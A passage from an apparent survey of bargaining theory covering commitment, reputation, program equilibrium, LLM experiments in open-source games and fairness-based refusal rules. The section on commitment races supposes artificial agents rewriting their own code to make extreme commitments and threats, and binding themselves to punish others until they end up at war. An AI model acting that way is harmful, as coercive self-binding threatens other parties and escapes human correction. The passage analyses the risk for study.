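The risk of impasse can also disappear if, before deciding whether to back down, each side learns how much the other would lose by doing so. Dutta's example is a dispute in India between the activist Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare would lose more support by backing down than the government would, and the government eventually did so.

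Suppose that A demands 80 of 100 units, B demands 60, and either side would incur a 30-unit penalty for backing down. A would still get 10 by accepting B's offer of 40, but B would end up at −10 by accepting A's offer of 20. A's greedy demand therefore strengthens B's commitment, so B sticks to its demand and A backs down.

If the cost is only 10, either agent would do better to back down than to accept an impasse. Dutta shows that if the agents observe the costs with a tiny error, the one with the larger demand backs down, provided its demand is sufficiently larger. Each agent therefore wants to demand less than the other, and no equilibrium leads to an impasse. This holds for any smooth distribution of costs that ranges from zero to more than the whole amount at stake. If the agents' costs are independent, high costs must be at least as likely as under a uniform distribution.

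### Very weak commitments

When the agents differ, we also need these models to explain who gets more. Crawford's model doesn't help much with this because it assumes a fixed compromise when both agents back down. As commitments become weaker, the agents' payoffs approach that assumed compromise.

Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* instead makes the compromise depend on the demands. Each agent tries to commit to a proposal, but the commitment holds with only a small probability. If it fails, the agent can either insist on its proposal or compromise, without knowing whether the other agent is also free to choose. If both compromise, they settle on a point between their proposals, such as the midpoint.

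An agent whose commitment attempt fails can still insist on its demand. If the other agent compromises, insisting gains it half the amount by which the two demands exceed the total. If the other's commitment holds, insisting loses it the whole deal. Each agent raises its demand until the other is only just willing to compromise. For example, suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, each agent's payoff is the number of units it gets, and each commitment attempt holds 10 percent of the time. Each agent then demands 55, and they usually settle on 50 each.

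As the chance that a commitment attempt succeeds approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash division. In the earlier example with a risk-averse B, suppose that attempts succeed 1 percent of the time. A then demands 67.4 units and B demands 33.9, so the midpoint gives A 66.8, compared with 66.7 under the Nash rule. At the Nash division, as in Nash's demand game, the two agents are equally tempted to risk the deal for a slightly larger share.

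Relative reliability still matters when both commitments are weak. If A's commitments hold twice as often as B's, and each side's payoff equals the number of units it receives, A's share approaches 66.7 units as both probabilities fall toward zero. An agent might gain from a commitment that almost nobody believes, provided its opponent's commitments are even less believable.

Tatur illustrates weak commitment with the Greek debt negotiations of 2015. In May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras ruled out any retreat on pensions and labour issues. In July, he accepted an 86 billion euro rescue package on terms that crossed almost all of his "red lines". In a German wage negotiation that year, the union IG Metall demanded a raise of 5.5 percent, employers offered 2.2 percent, and they settled on 3.4 percent. These cases fit the idea that opening demands shape a later compromise, but they don't show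 that the demands changed the result. The wage settlement was below 3.85 percent, the midpoint between the demand and the offer, which could reflect the employers' greater bargaining skill or something outside the model.

### When larger concessions cost more

A leader who gives up a small part of a public demand may lose less support than one who gives up most of it. In *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, Dutta (2012) studies agents who lose more from backing down the more they concede. Both agents know from the start how large these losses would be.

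Suppose an agent incurs a penalty of 1 unit of payoff for each unit it concedes, on top of losing the unit itself. A plans to demand 80, leaving 20 for B. If B demands 45 instead, the demands overlap by 25 units. B would rather have no deal than concede, since it would get 20 units and incur a penalty of 25. A would still gain 30 by conceding, because it would get 55 units and incur the same penalty. A therefore concedes, so the original 80–20 division can't be an equilibrium.

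With these penalties for conceding, A's equilibrium share can be anything from 33.3 to 66.7 units. If each agent instead loses 10 units of payoff for every unit it concedes, the range narrows to 47.6–52.4. If A loses 20 per unit and B loses 10, A gets between 64.5 and 67.7. An agent therefore benefits from increasing its own penalty for conceding.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) lets the agents make new demands each time they fail to agree. If they would abandon any plan whenever another was better for both, they agree immediately. As the penalty per unit conceded grows without limit, their division approaches Kalai's proportional rule, which keeps the agents' gains in a fixed ratio. That ratio depends on their patience and the relative size of their penalties.

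The result differs from Tatur's when B is risk-averse. If the agents are equally patient and have the same concession costs in payoff terms, both get the same payoff, so A gets 61.8 units and B gets 38.2. Tatur's model gives B 33.3. Proportional rules normally require us to compare the agents' payoffs, but here the concession costs provide the comparison. Doubling A's payoff scale also doubles A's concession costs, so the division in units stays the same.

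Dutta also finds equilibria with delay, in which agents start with extreme demands and moderate them over time. These equilibria are possible when the agents keep to a plan even though both would gain by settling sooner.

### Stubborn opponents and reputation

Commitment can also come from a reputation for stubbornness. Abreu and Gul (2000) assume that each agent has a small chance of being a type that never accepts less than its demand. Flexible agents can imitate this type by holding out. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2024) describes the result as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

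Suppose A demands 80 units and B demands 60, and each has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn. For both agents, a deal loses 10 percent of its value with each week of delay. B would get 20 by giving in now, so it loses about 2 units by waiting a week. If A gives in first, B gets 40 more. B is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in if A gives in at 5 percent per week. By the same calculation, A is indifferent if B gives in at 10 percent per week.

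The longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. B's reputation for stubbornness grows faster than A's because a flexible B would have given in sooner. If both start at 1 percent, B's reputation would reach certainty after 46 weeks and A's after 92. But both must reach certainty at the same time, since a flexible agent would stop waiting once it knew that its opponent would never give in. So A has to give in at the very start with a probability of 90 percent. If A doesn't give in then, its reputation jumps from 1 to 10 percent and takes another 46 weeks to reach certainty.

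If the chance of being stubborn is 0.01 percent, A gives in immediately 99 percent of the time. So when the agents are equally patient and stubbornness is rare, the agent who demands more almost always gives in. If the agents can choose from many demands, the outcome approaches the division from Rubinstein's game with rapid offers, where the more patient agent gets more.

Being somewhat more likely to be stubborn doesn't help an agent in this limit, unlike in Tatur's model. Tatur notes that in a related model by Kambe, the division stays the same even if one agent is three times as likely as the other to become stubborn. Reputations grow exponentially, so starting with three times the reputation saves only a fixed amount of time, which matters less the longer reputations take to build.

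Ekmekci and Zhang add a court or another outside authority. An agent with a justified claim issues an ultimatum whenever it gets the chance, and the opponent has to give in or let the authority decide. An agent without a justified claim can bluff by issuing an ultimatum too. Being able to do this may help the bluffer, but if it stays silent, the opponent has more reason to doubt its claim, because a justified agent would probably have issued an ultimatum by then.

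When justified claims are very rare and many demands are possible, the option to go to court never helps the agent that has it. Suppose both agents discount the future at 10 percent per week and only A can go to court. If A's chances to issue a justified ultimatum arrive at a rate below 10 percent per week, A still gets 50 units. At 30 percent, A gets only 25 units, the same as if it were three times as impatient.

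A long standoff can occur even if neither side is a stubborn type. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two agents who commit to incompatible offers, where each commitment wears off at a random time. The agents reach a deal when either commitment ends, and the terms are more equal if commitments wear off faster.

### Where the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what they assume happens after incompatible demands.

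| Model | After incompatible demands | Risk of no deal | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford | Each agent learns privately whether it can afford to back down | Unavoidable if high costs are unlikely enough | Depends on the assumed compromise |
| Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) | Chance determines who has to back down | q² | Depends on the assumed compromise |
| Tatur | Free agents can meet between their demands | Almost none when commitments are weak | Nash |
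| Dutta (2023) | Larger concessions cost more | None if agents abandon plans that are worse for both | Kalai's proportional rule |
| Abreu and Gul | Each waits for the other to give in | Delay, which becomes rare as stubborn types do | Favours the more patient agent |

Predicting a real negotiation therefore requires knowing how much each side would lose by retreating and whether the other side can observe that loss. The experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen can't show which model is best, because its commitments never failed.

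When more than two players bargain, the voting rule affects whether the outcome is efficient. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal below some threshold, and each declaration binds with a fixed probability. If agreement must be unanimous, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small and commitments are fairly reliable. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. This is plausibly because a majority can leave out anyone who demands too much, so players gain less leverage by holding out.

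### Commitment races

If one agent can commit before the other, both have a reason to hurry. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. He calls them both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten others they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

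If A commits to demanding 80 units and B finds out, a B of this kind accepts 20. Who moves first depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they commit. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, neither has moved first in this sense. An agent can therefore lose bargaining power by learning about the other before making its own commitment.

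But an agent that commits early knows less and has had less time to consider which commitments are wise. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution gives as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. Years later they meet and end up at war. We saw earlier that agents who commit to these two rules can fail to reach a deal. If they also commit to punishing each other, they can end up far worse off than at the disagreement point.

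Kokotajlo thinks artificial agents might be more prone than people to committing to demands first. They could make extreme commitments by changing their own code, and others might find those commitments easier to believe. The agents might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputation. He isn't certain that this is a big problem, but thinks the possibility deserves more study.

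One reply is that racing to commit first helps only against agents who yield. Suppose that a fraction y of the agents A might meet would accept 20 units if A committed to demanding 80, and that the rest would refuse, leaving A with nothing. A then expects 80y units from committing and 50 from proposing an equal split that everyone accepts, so committing is better only if more than 62.5 percent of the others would yield. On this view, sensible agents would adopt a policy that makes greedy demands unprofitable, such as rejecting them often enough, and nobody would have a reason to race.

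Kokotajlo agrees that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle such situations well, but he worries that we might build agents that don't. In standard game theory, an agent chooses its best response to what others have done, which works well in many settings, especially those with only one agent. Before it develops a better approach, a system that reasons this way might discover the advantage of committing early. It might then make a bad commitment, even if it would have seen the mistake with more time.

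A policy of never yielding also doesn't protect an agent from opponents who have already bound themselves. Suppose a fraction x of B's opponents have committed to demanding 80 out of 100, and the rest will split equally. If B yields to the greedy opponents, its expected payoff is 50 − 30x. If B refuses, it gets nothing from them, so refusing is better only if it reduces the number of greedy opponents by more than 40 percent. For example, if B's policy cuts the fraction of greedy opponents from 40 to 10 percent, its expected payoff rises from 38 to 45. If the fraction stays at 40 percent, B gets only 30.

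Refusing therefore works as a deterrent only if opponents can predict it before they commit. But the race gives them a reason not to find out. An opponent may fear that it would feel compelled to lower its demand if it learned B would refuse. It might then commit to 80 without checking how B would respond, hoping that B will adapt instead. B could commit without checking for the same reason.

Another possible solution is for both agents to avoid learning about each other until they have thought carefully. Without time pressure, each could choose a moderate demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's. But B might then be tempted to make an exception and yield to any opponent that committed to a greedy demand without knowing about the exception. Since the exception couldn't have influenced those opponents, B would gain 20 units from each of them without encouraging more to commit.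 But if enough agents reason like B, committing blindly to a greedy demand becomes worthwhile.

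## Conditional commitments that secure an agreed division

Two agents can use conditional commitments instead of committing to greedy demands. Each binds itself to an agreed division only if the other does the same, so neither has to go first and trust the other to follow.

### Matching commitments in Chicken

In the game of Chicken, described earlier, each driver can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The payoffs below, with A's first, come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

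| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9 / −9 | 5 / 1 |
| A swerves | 1 / 5 | 3 / 3 |

Each agent does best to dare if it expects the other to swerve, and to swerve if it expects the other to dare. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomisation, in which one agent dares and the other swerves. Each agent prefers the one in which it dares. In a third equilibrium, each agent dares with probability 1/6 and expects a payoff of about 2.7.

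Suppose A and B agree to toss a coin and that the winner will dare and the loser will swerve. Each then expects 3. To secure this agreement, they adopt identical devices. Each device follows the coin toss if the other device matches it, and dares otherwise.

If B adopts any other device, A dares. B then gets 1 by swerving or −9 by daring, both less than the 3 it expects from matching. The same is true for A, so neither gains by deviating.

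The agents could also get 3 each by both agreeing to swerve, but either could then gain 2 by daring at the last moment. The coin toss removes this temptation, because the loser would crash if it dared. They can also weight the toss. If A dares three times in four and B dares the rest of the time, A expects 4 and B expects 2.

This equilibrium assumes that neither agent can act on the other's commitment before making its own. If B visibly binds itself to dare before A has adopted a device, A does best to swerve, and B gets 5. Conditional commitments alone therefore don't end the commitment race. But if A adopts its device first and B sees it, B does best to match it, so A can commit early and still leave B with an equal share.

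### Commitments that refer to each other

Two conditional commitments can be circular. In one prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If each agent commits to doing whatever the other does, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their commitments don't determine which. If instead A commits to doing the same as B while B commits to doing the opposite of A, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

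*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

Their solution makes each commitment respond to the other commitment rather than to the resulting action. If both shops advertise a price of $500 and each promises to charge $50 less than the other's advertised price, both charge $450. The devices in Chicken avoid circularity the same way. Before either agent acts, each device checks whether the other matches it.

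An earlier model, by Howard (1971), used an infinite hierarchy instead. At the lowest level, an agent chose an action, and at each higher level it chose a response to the other agent's rule one level below. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model was rarely applied because it was complex.

### The commitment folk theorem

In game theory, a folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The best-known folk theorems concern repeated games, where agents can punish each other in later rounds. Kalai and colleagues prove one for games that agents play only once.

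Their theorem covers any game with two players and a finite number of actions. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The theorem states that a single set of commitment devices lets the players reach, in a Nash equilibrium, any pair of expected payoffs that gives each at least its maximin payoff and that they could reach together, including by lottery.

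The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, that each device can respond to the other, and that the devices are binding. Participation is voluntary, so a player can choose an action without making a conditional commitment. The other player's device then can't respond to which action that player chose.

In the proof, each device specifies a lottery over outcomes (such as the coin toss in Chicken), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices specify the same lottery, the players follow it. Otherwise, they take their fallback actions.

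The players can use their numbers to run the lottery without an outsider. The devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. In Chicken, A could dare if the result is below 0.5, and B could dare otherwise. If B picks its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever A picks, so A can't rig the lottery. Naming a different lottery doesn't help A either, because B then falls back on a strategy that holds A to its maximin payoff. If that strategy has to be unpredictable, B picks its fallback action at random beforehand, and A's device can't respond to the choice.

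In Chicken, the maximin payoff is 1, which an agent can guarantee by swerving. The agents can therefore sustain any feasible pair of payoffs in which both get at least 1. Some of these pairs are wasteful. For example, the agents could agree that both will dare with probability 1/6 and both will swerve otherwise. Each would then expect only 1, but neither could gain by refusing to join.

### The punishment for not joining

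These agreements hold because an agent that doesn't join gets a worse outcome. If B refuses and dares, A's fallback gives A −9, when swerving would have given it 1. The fallback is therefore a threat in the sense used in this report. Agents dividing 100 units don't need a threat, because their fallback can be to refuse any deal, which leaves an agent that doesn't join no worse off than at the disagreement point.

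The fallback in Chicken can also be milder. Suppose that A dares with probability p if the devices don't match. B then expects 5 − 14p from daring and 3 − 2p from swerving. For both to be worse than the 3 that B expects from joining, p only has to exceed one-seventh. If A dares 20 percent of the time, for example, B can expect at most 2.6 from staying out.

Unequal agreements require harsher fallbacks against the agent that gets less. If B expects only 2 from the agreement, A's fallback has to be to dare at least half the time, or B would do better to stay out and swerve. If B expects only 1, A's fallback has to be to dare every time.

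The theorem also covers extortion. In the earlier example, A could spend 5 units to destroy 30 of B's, so B's maximin payoff falls from 0 to −30. Two matching devices can then sustain an agreement in which B gives up all 100 units and pays A another 10, because B would lose even more by refusing. An agreement that neither agent would leave may therefore still be unfair, or leave one of them worse off than if they had never met.

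### Program equilibrium

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea of using computer programs as such devices to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, formalised it, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

In Tennenholtz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the two players' programs are identical and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, each gets 3. If only one does, that program defects, so the other player gets at most 1.

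Tennenholtz extends this to any finite game and any number of players. If everyone submits the same program, they follow an agreed plan. If one player submits a different program, the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force.

In Tennenholtz's theorem, the players can randomise only independently of each other. This doesn't limit the efficient divisions in Chicken, because B can always swerve while A dares half the time, which gives A 4 and B 2. It does limit them in a game from Kalai and colleagues, where each player either fights or relinquishes. Each gets 2 if both fight and nothing if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. A coin toss to decide who relinquishes would give each player 5 on average. If they randomise independently, the best equal payoff is 3.125, when each relinquishes three-eighths of the time. With Kalai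 and colleagues' devices, the players can each get 5 because the devices share a lottery.

### When the programs are not identical

Requiring identical programs makes the agreement fragile. If A adds a blank line to its program, the two files no longer match, even though the program behaves the same way. For this reason, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

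In the prisoner's dilemma, an accidental mismatch reduces each agent's payoff from 3 to 1. In Chicken, it reduces each payoff from 3 to −9 if the fallback is always to dare. If accidents happen with probability e, an agent's expected payoff from joining is 3 − 12e, and it would do better to swerve unconditionally if e were above one-sixth. With the milder fallback of daring 20 percent of the time, an accidental mismatch leaves each agent with an expected payoff of about 2.5.

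Another approach is to check what the other program will do rather than how it is written. A program could cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and defect otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, the program never cooperates with one that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that such programs can cooperate even if their code differs.

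*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Critch and co-authors that two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs. This outcome is less obvious because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems to require an endless series of proofs about proofs.

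The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem applies when a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable. The system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists.

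This method is hard to apply to ordinary software. Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that programmers have made it work only in a specially built logical language, and considers it hopeless for verifying an arbitrary program written by an opponent.

A program could also run the other program to see what it does. But if each starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability, such as 5 percent. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without checking, and every program above it copies that choice. At 5 percent, this takes about 20 steps on average. A program that always defects would get an average payoff of only 1.2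 against this one, compared with 3 from cooperation. This approach also treats two programs alike if they behave alike, so blank lines no longer matter.

### Experiments with readable strategies

Entrants in a 2013 open tournament submitted programs that could read each other's code. According to Glass, analysing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and acted at random.

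Language models can now do some of this analysis. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent after they scrambled every name in the code.

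Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language-model agents write programs to play each other. They ran each experiment ten times, and in each run the agents wrote new programs ten times. Before each rewrite, an agent could see the other's previous program and the results so far. In the first round, the programs often read the opponent's code as they played. Later programs read it much less and relied more on the opponent's past moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, many came to use simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection. Because each pair played repeatedly, ordinary reciprocity could explain much of the cooperation, so it isn't clear how much the readable code contributed.

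Glass used short texts instead of code to describe strategies. In his game, one player reads the text describing the other's strategy, then either splits a sum equally or takes it all. A language model is given both players' texts and outputs the first player's choice. Glass paired nine strategies with each other and with themselves. A strategy that shares if and only if the other would share with it scored highest, at 59.1. A strategy that always takes everything scored lowest, at 40.4.

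When the winning strategy was paired with itself, its text allowed either both players sharing or both taking. The judging model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model, not the strategy. Two other models agreed with at least 78 of its 81 decisions, but all three could share the same bias. An agent that relies on such a strategy therefore also relies on the judge to resolve the ambiguity in its favour.

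Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models in four games where each player is tempted to act selfishly. When the models played once without any way to commit, they consistently defected. Mediators and contracts produced more cooperation than repeated play or reputations. A mediator acts for every player that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see in advance. The plan can be to cooperate only if every player delegates, which has the same effect as a set of matching devices. Contracts make players pay each other depending on what they do.

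### What has to be visible and binding

A device can respond to a refusal only if it can detect one. Duclaux and colleagues simulated prisoner's dilemmas in which programs received only partial information about each other. More information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and it also increased cooperation when successful programs were allowed to spread.

Even full inspection doesn't help if an agent can change its program afterwards. *Conditional Recall* (2025) raises this problem for program equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could show a matching program, replace it with one that defects, and get a payoff of 5 instead of 3. A third party could prevent this by holding a deposit of more than 2 units from each agent, which the agent loses if it defects.

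Which part of the commitment must be binding depends on the game. Suppose that in Chicken, A secretly switches to a program that always dares, while B follows the coin toss. A gets 5 when it wins the toss and −9 when it loses, for an average of −2, so it has no reason to switch. But if B refuses to join and dares, A would want to abandon its fallback of daring and swerve instead. A therefore has to be bound to its punishment, but not to the toss. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents need binding to cooperate but not to defect.

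### Private information

So far, the agents have known each other's payoffs. Kalai and colleagues show that commitment devices can also transmit information. In their example, a treasure is equally likely to be in A's town, in B's town or in a third place. Each agent knows only whether the treasure is in its own town. They can't communicate, and both must go to the right place to dig it up. Without devices, they can succeed at most two-thirds of the time.

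Suppose each agent can adopt either a stubborn device, which always sends the agent to its own town, or a flexible one. A flexible device sends its owner to the other agent's town if the other's device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. If each agent adopts the stubborn device only when the treasure is in its own town, the agents always find it.

Both agents in that example want to share information, but bargainers often don't. Suppose A and B can divide 100 units if they agree. Otherwise, B can get either 70 or 20 units elsewhere. Both amounts are equally likely, and only B knows which it can get. If A makes a single final offer, an offer of 70 always succeeds and leaves A with 30. An offer of 20 succeeds half the time and leaves A with 40 on average, so A offers 20. The deal then fails half the time, even though it would have produced 30 units more than B's alternative.

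B could prove what its alternative is worth, but A would then offer exactly that amount, so B would gain nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies devices that reveal private information only if the other agent's device meets a condition. B could set its device to reveal the alternative's value only if A has committed to giving B that value plus a quarter of the gain from the deal. B would then get 77.5 units if its alternative is worth 70, and 40 if it is worth 20. A would get 22.5 or 60, for an average of 41.25. They would always reach a deal, and both would do better than under A's final offer.

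DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that gives conditions under which such devices can lead to efficient agreements without a mediator. In the example, B's alternative has to be verifiable, because if a claim were enough, B would always claim 70. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows which agreements conditional commitments can sustain when agents have private information. In any such agreement, no agent gains by acting as though its information were different, and each expects at least what it could secure alone, given what it knows.

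### Treaties, escrow and smart contracts

An ordinary contract is a conditional commitment, because neither side is bound until both sign. Similarly, many treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) suggest that countries negotiating over the climate could go further and pass laws whose obligations depend on the terms of other countries' laws. Such a law would bind a country less firmly than the devices in the theorem, because a legislature could later repeal it.

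In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a payment until the other side has done its part. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, can do something similar without a person holding the payment. Other parties can often inspect its code, and it can make one transfer depend on another. But it directly controls only the assets that people have placed in it, so it can't make a driver in a game of Chicken swerve. At most, it can take a deposit from a driver who doesn't swerve, and it needs reliable information about what happened to do that.

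Conditional commitments can also help the parties at the expense of others. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price. This removes each shop's reason to undercut the others, so they can all charge the monopoly price, even though the promise seems to benefit customers.

### Choosing which agreement to secure

The folk theorem doesn't determine which agreement the agents choose. In Chicken, they can sustain every lottery between (5, 1) and (1, 5). If A's device specifies a lottery that gives A an expected payoff of 4 and B's specifies one that gives each agent 3, the devices don't match. With the harshest fallback, both agents then dare and get −9 each.

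DiGiovanni and colleagues show how this can happen even when each agent chooses sensibly given what it expects. In their example, two programs schedule a meeting for A and B. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, both sides get nothing. If each side expects the other's program to give way to a fixed demand, each does best to submit a program that always chooses its own favourite slot, and the meeting never takes place.

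Negotiating first doesn't necessarily help. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, an agent will refuse the coin toss in Chicken if it expects to do better without an agreement. If A thinks B will swerve with probability c, A expects 14c − 9 from daring, which is more than the 3 it expects from the toss if c is above about 86 percent. If both agents are this confident, neither accepts the toss, though they can't both be right. An agent that isn't this confident also has a reason to pretend that it is.

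Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an office with many possible contracts, where a buyer and a seller have a deal only if they sign the same one. They think people who can talk beforehand are fairly likely to do so. A bargaining rule would give them something more definite to agree on. If both agents accept (1, 1) as the disagreement point in Chicken, both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give each agent 3.

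But if A insists that without an agreement it would dare and B would swerve, the disagreement point is (5, 1). A's payoff is then already as high as it can be, so any rule that leaves neither agent worse off gives A 5 and B 1. The agents therefore have to agree on the disagreement point as well as the rule. Kalai and colleagues suggest offering agents only devices that lead to fair outcomes, but someone would first have to decide which outcomes are fair.

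## Refusing unfair offers when ideas of fairness differ

Matching devices fail when A and B specify different agreements, which can happen even if neither is trying to gain an advantage. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two players have to choose the same concert. The first concert is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, the second is worth 2 to each, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The first concert gives the larger total, the second is better for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between them maximises the Nash product. Each choice follows a principle, and two companies that train negotiating programs separately might build in different principles. In simulations, learning algorithms designed to cooperate failed to do so in games of this kind.

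Suppose A proposes how to split 100 units with B, who considers 50 each fair. If B accepts every offer, an A that can predict this will offer almost nothing. If B rejects every offer below 50, A can't gain by being greedy, but B also loses the whole deal with an honest A who thinks B's fair share is 49.9. If B always splits the difference between their two standards, A can gain by exaggerating, getting 58.3 units by claiming that 66.7 is fair and 70 by claiming 90.

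### Accepting some of the time

The wiki page *ultimatum game* describes a rule by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that avoids both extremes. B accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that A would have done better to ask for its fair share.

Suppose B thinks A's fair share is F, and A demands D, which is more than F. If B accepts with probability q, A expects qD units. Asking for the fair share would have given A F units for certain, so the demand doesn't pay if

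qD < F, which means q < F/D.

In Yudkowsky's example, A demands $6 out of $10 and B considers $5 fair. B accepts slightly less than five-sixths of the time, so A expects slightly less than $5. If B accepts 83 percent of the time, A expects $4.98 and B $3.32. At exactly five-sixths, A would expect $5 and have no reason to prefer an even split.

The same rule applies to the earlier disagreement in which B can use at most 50 units. A demands its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 66.7, while B holds to the Nash division of 50 each. B accepts just under 75 percent of the time, so A gets about 50 units on average and B about 25. If both refused to go below their own standards, they would get nothing.

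The table shows how the loss grows with A's demand when B thinks A's fair share is 50.

| A's demand | B accepts just under | A expects about | B expects about | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 98.0% | 50 | 48.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 83.3% | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 66.7 | 75.0% | 50 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 55.6% | 50 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

B bears almost all of the loss, because the rule keeps A's expected share close to F. When the disagreement is small, B loses about 2 units for each extra unit that A demands. One comes from the worse terms when B accepts, and the other from the chance that B refuses.

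The rule works best when the standards are close. In the earlier case where B is risk-averse, A insists on its Nash share of 66.7 units, while B's Kalai-Smorodinsky standard gives A 61.8. B accepts just under 93 percent of the time, so the agents lose about 7 units on average instead of all 100.

The outcome also depends on who makes the offer. Suppose B can use at most 50 units and proposes an equal split, and A applies the rule. A thinks B's fair share is 33.3 units, so it accepts just under two-thirds of the time, and each agent gets about 33.3 units on average.

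If A gets something when B refuses, F and D have to measure A's gains over that amount. Suppose A could get 20 units elsewhere, so B thinks A's fair share is 60, and A demands 75. If B accepted 80 percent of the time, or 60/75, A would average 64 units, more than its fair share. A's gains over 20 are 40 from the fair share and 55 from the demand, so B has to accept less than 40/55 of the time, or about 73 percent.

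### Fallbacks that are worse for both sides

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, had earlier proposed a method that doesn't use a lottery. Each agent prepares a list of outcomes that starts with the division it considers fair, and each later outcome is worse for both agents than the one before. With the agent's own payoff first, a list might begin (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The agent can accept less than its fair share, but only if the other agent also gets less than it would under the first division on the list. The other agent therefore gains nothing by claiming a more favourable standard.

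Suppose B can use only 50 units, and lets A have 50 units minus a tenth of a unit for every unit B gets below 50. A applies the same penalty to its own standard, which gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3. The best outcome both can accept gives A 48.1 units and B 31.5, and leaves 20.4 unused.

Under the fallback, B does better than the 25 units it can expect from random refusal, because refusing at random reduces both agents' shares by the same percentage, whereas the fallback reduces mainly A's demand and leaves B with nearly everything A was willing to give it. The fallback works only if the agents can leave part of the gains unused and don't divide them later. If A expects to reopen talks and divide the other 20.4 units, the penalty no longer deters it.

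The size of the penalty matters as much as the choice of method.

| Method | A | B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist on their own standard | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A proposes, B refuses a quarter of the time | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Fallbacks, penalty of 0.5 per unit | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 |
| Fallbacks, penalty of 0.1 per unit | 48.1 | 31.5 | 20.4 |
| Fallbacks, no penalty | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

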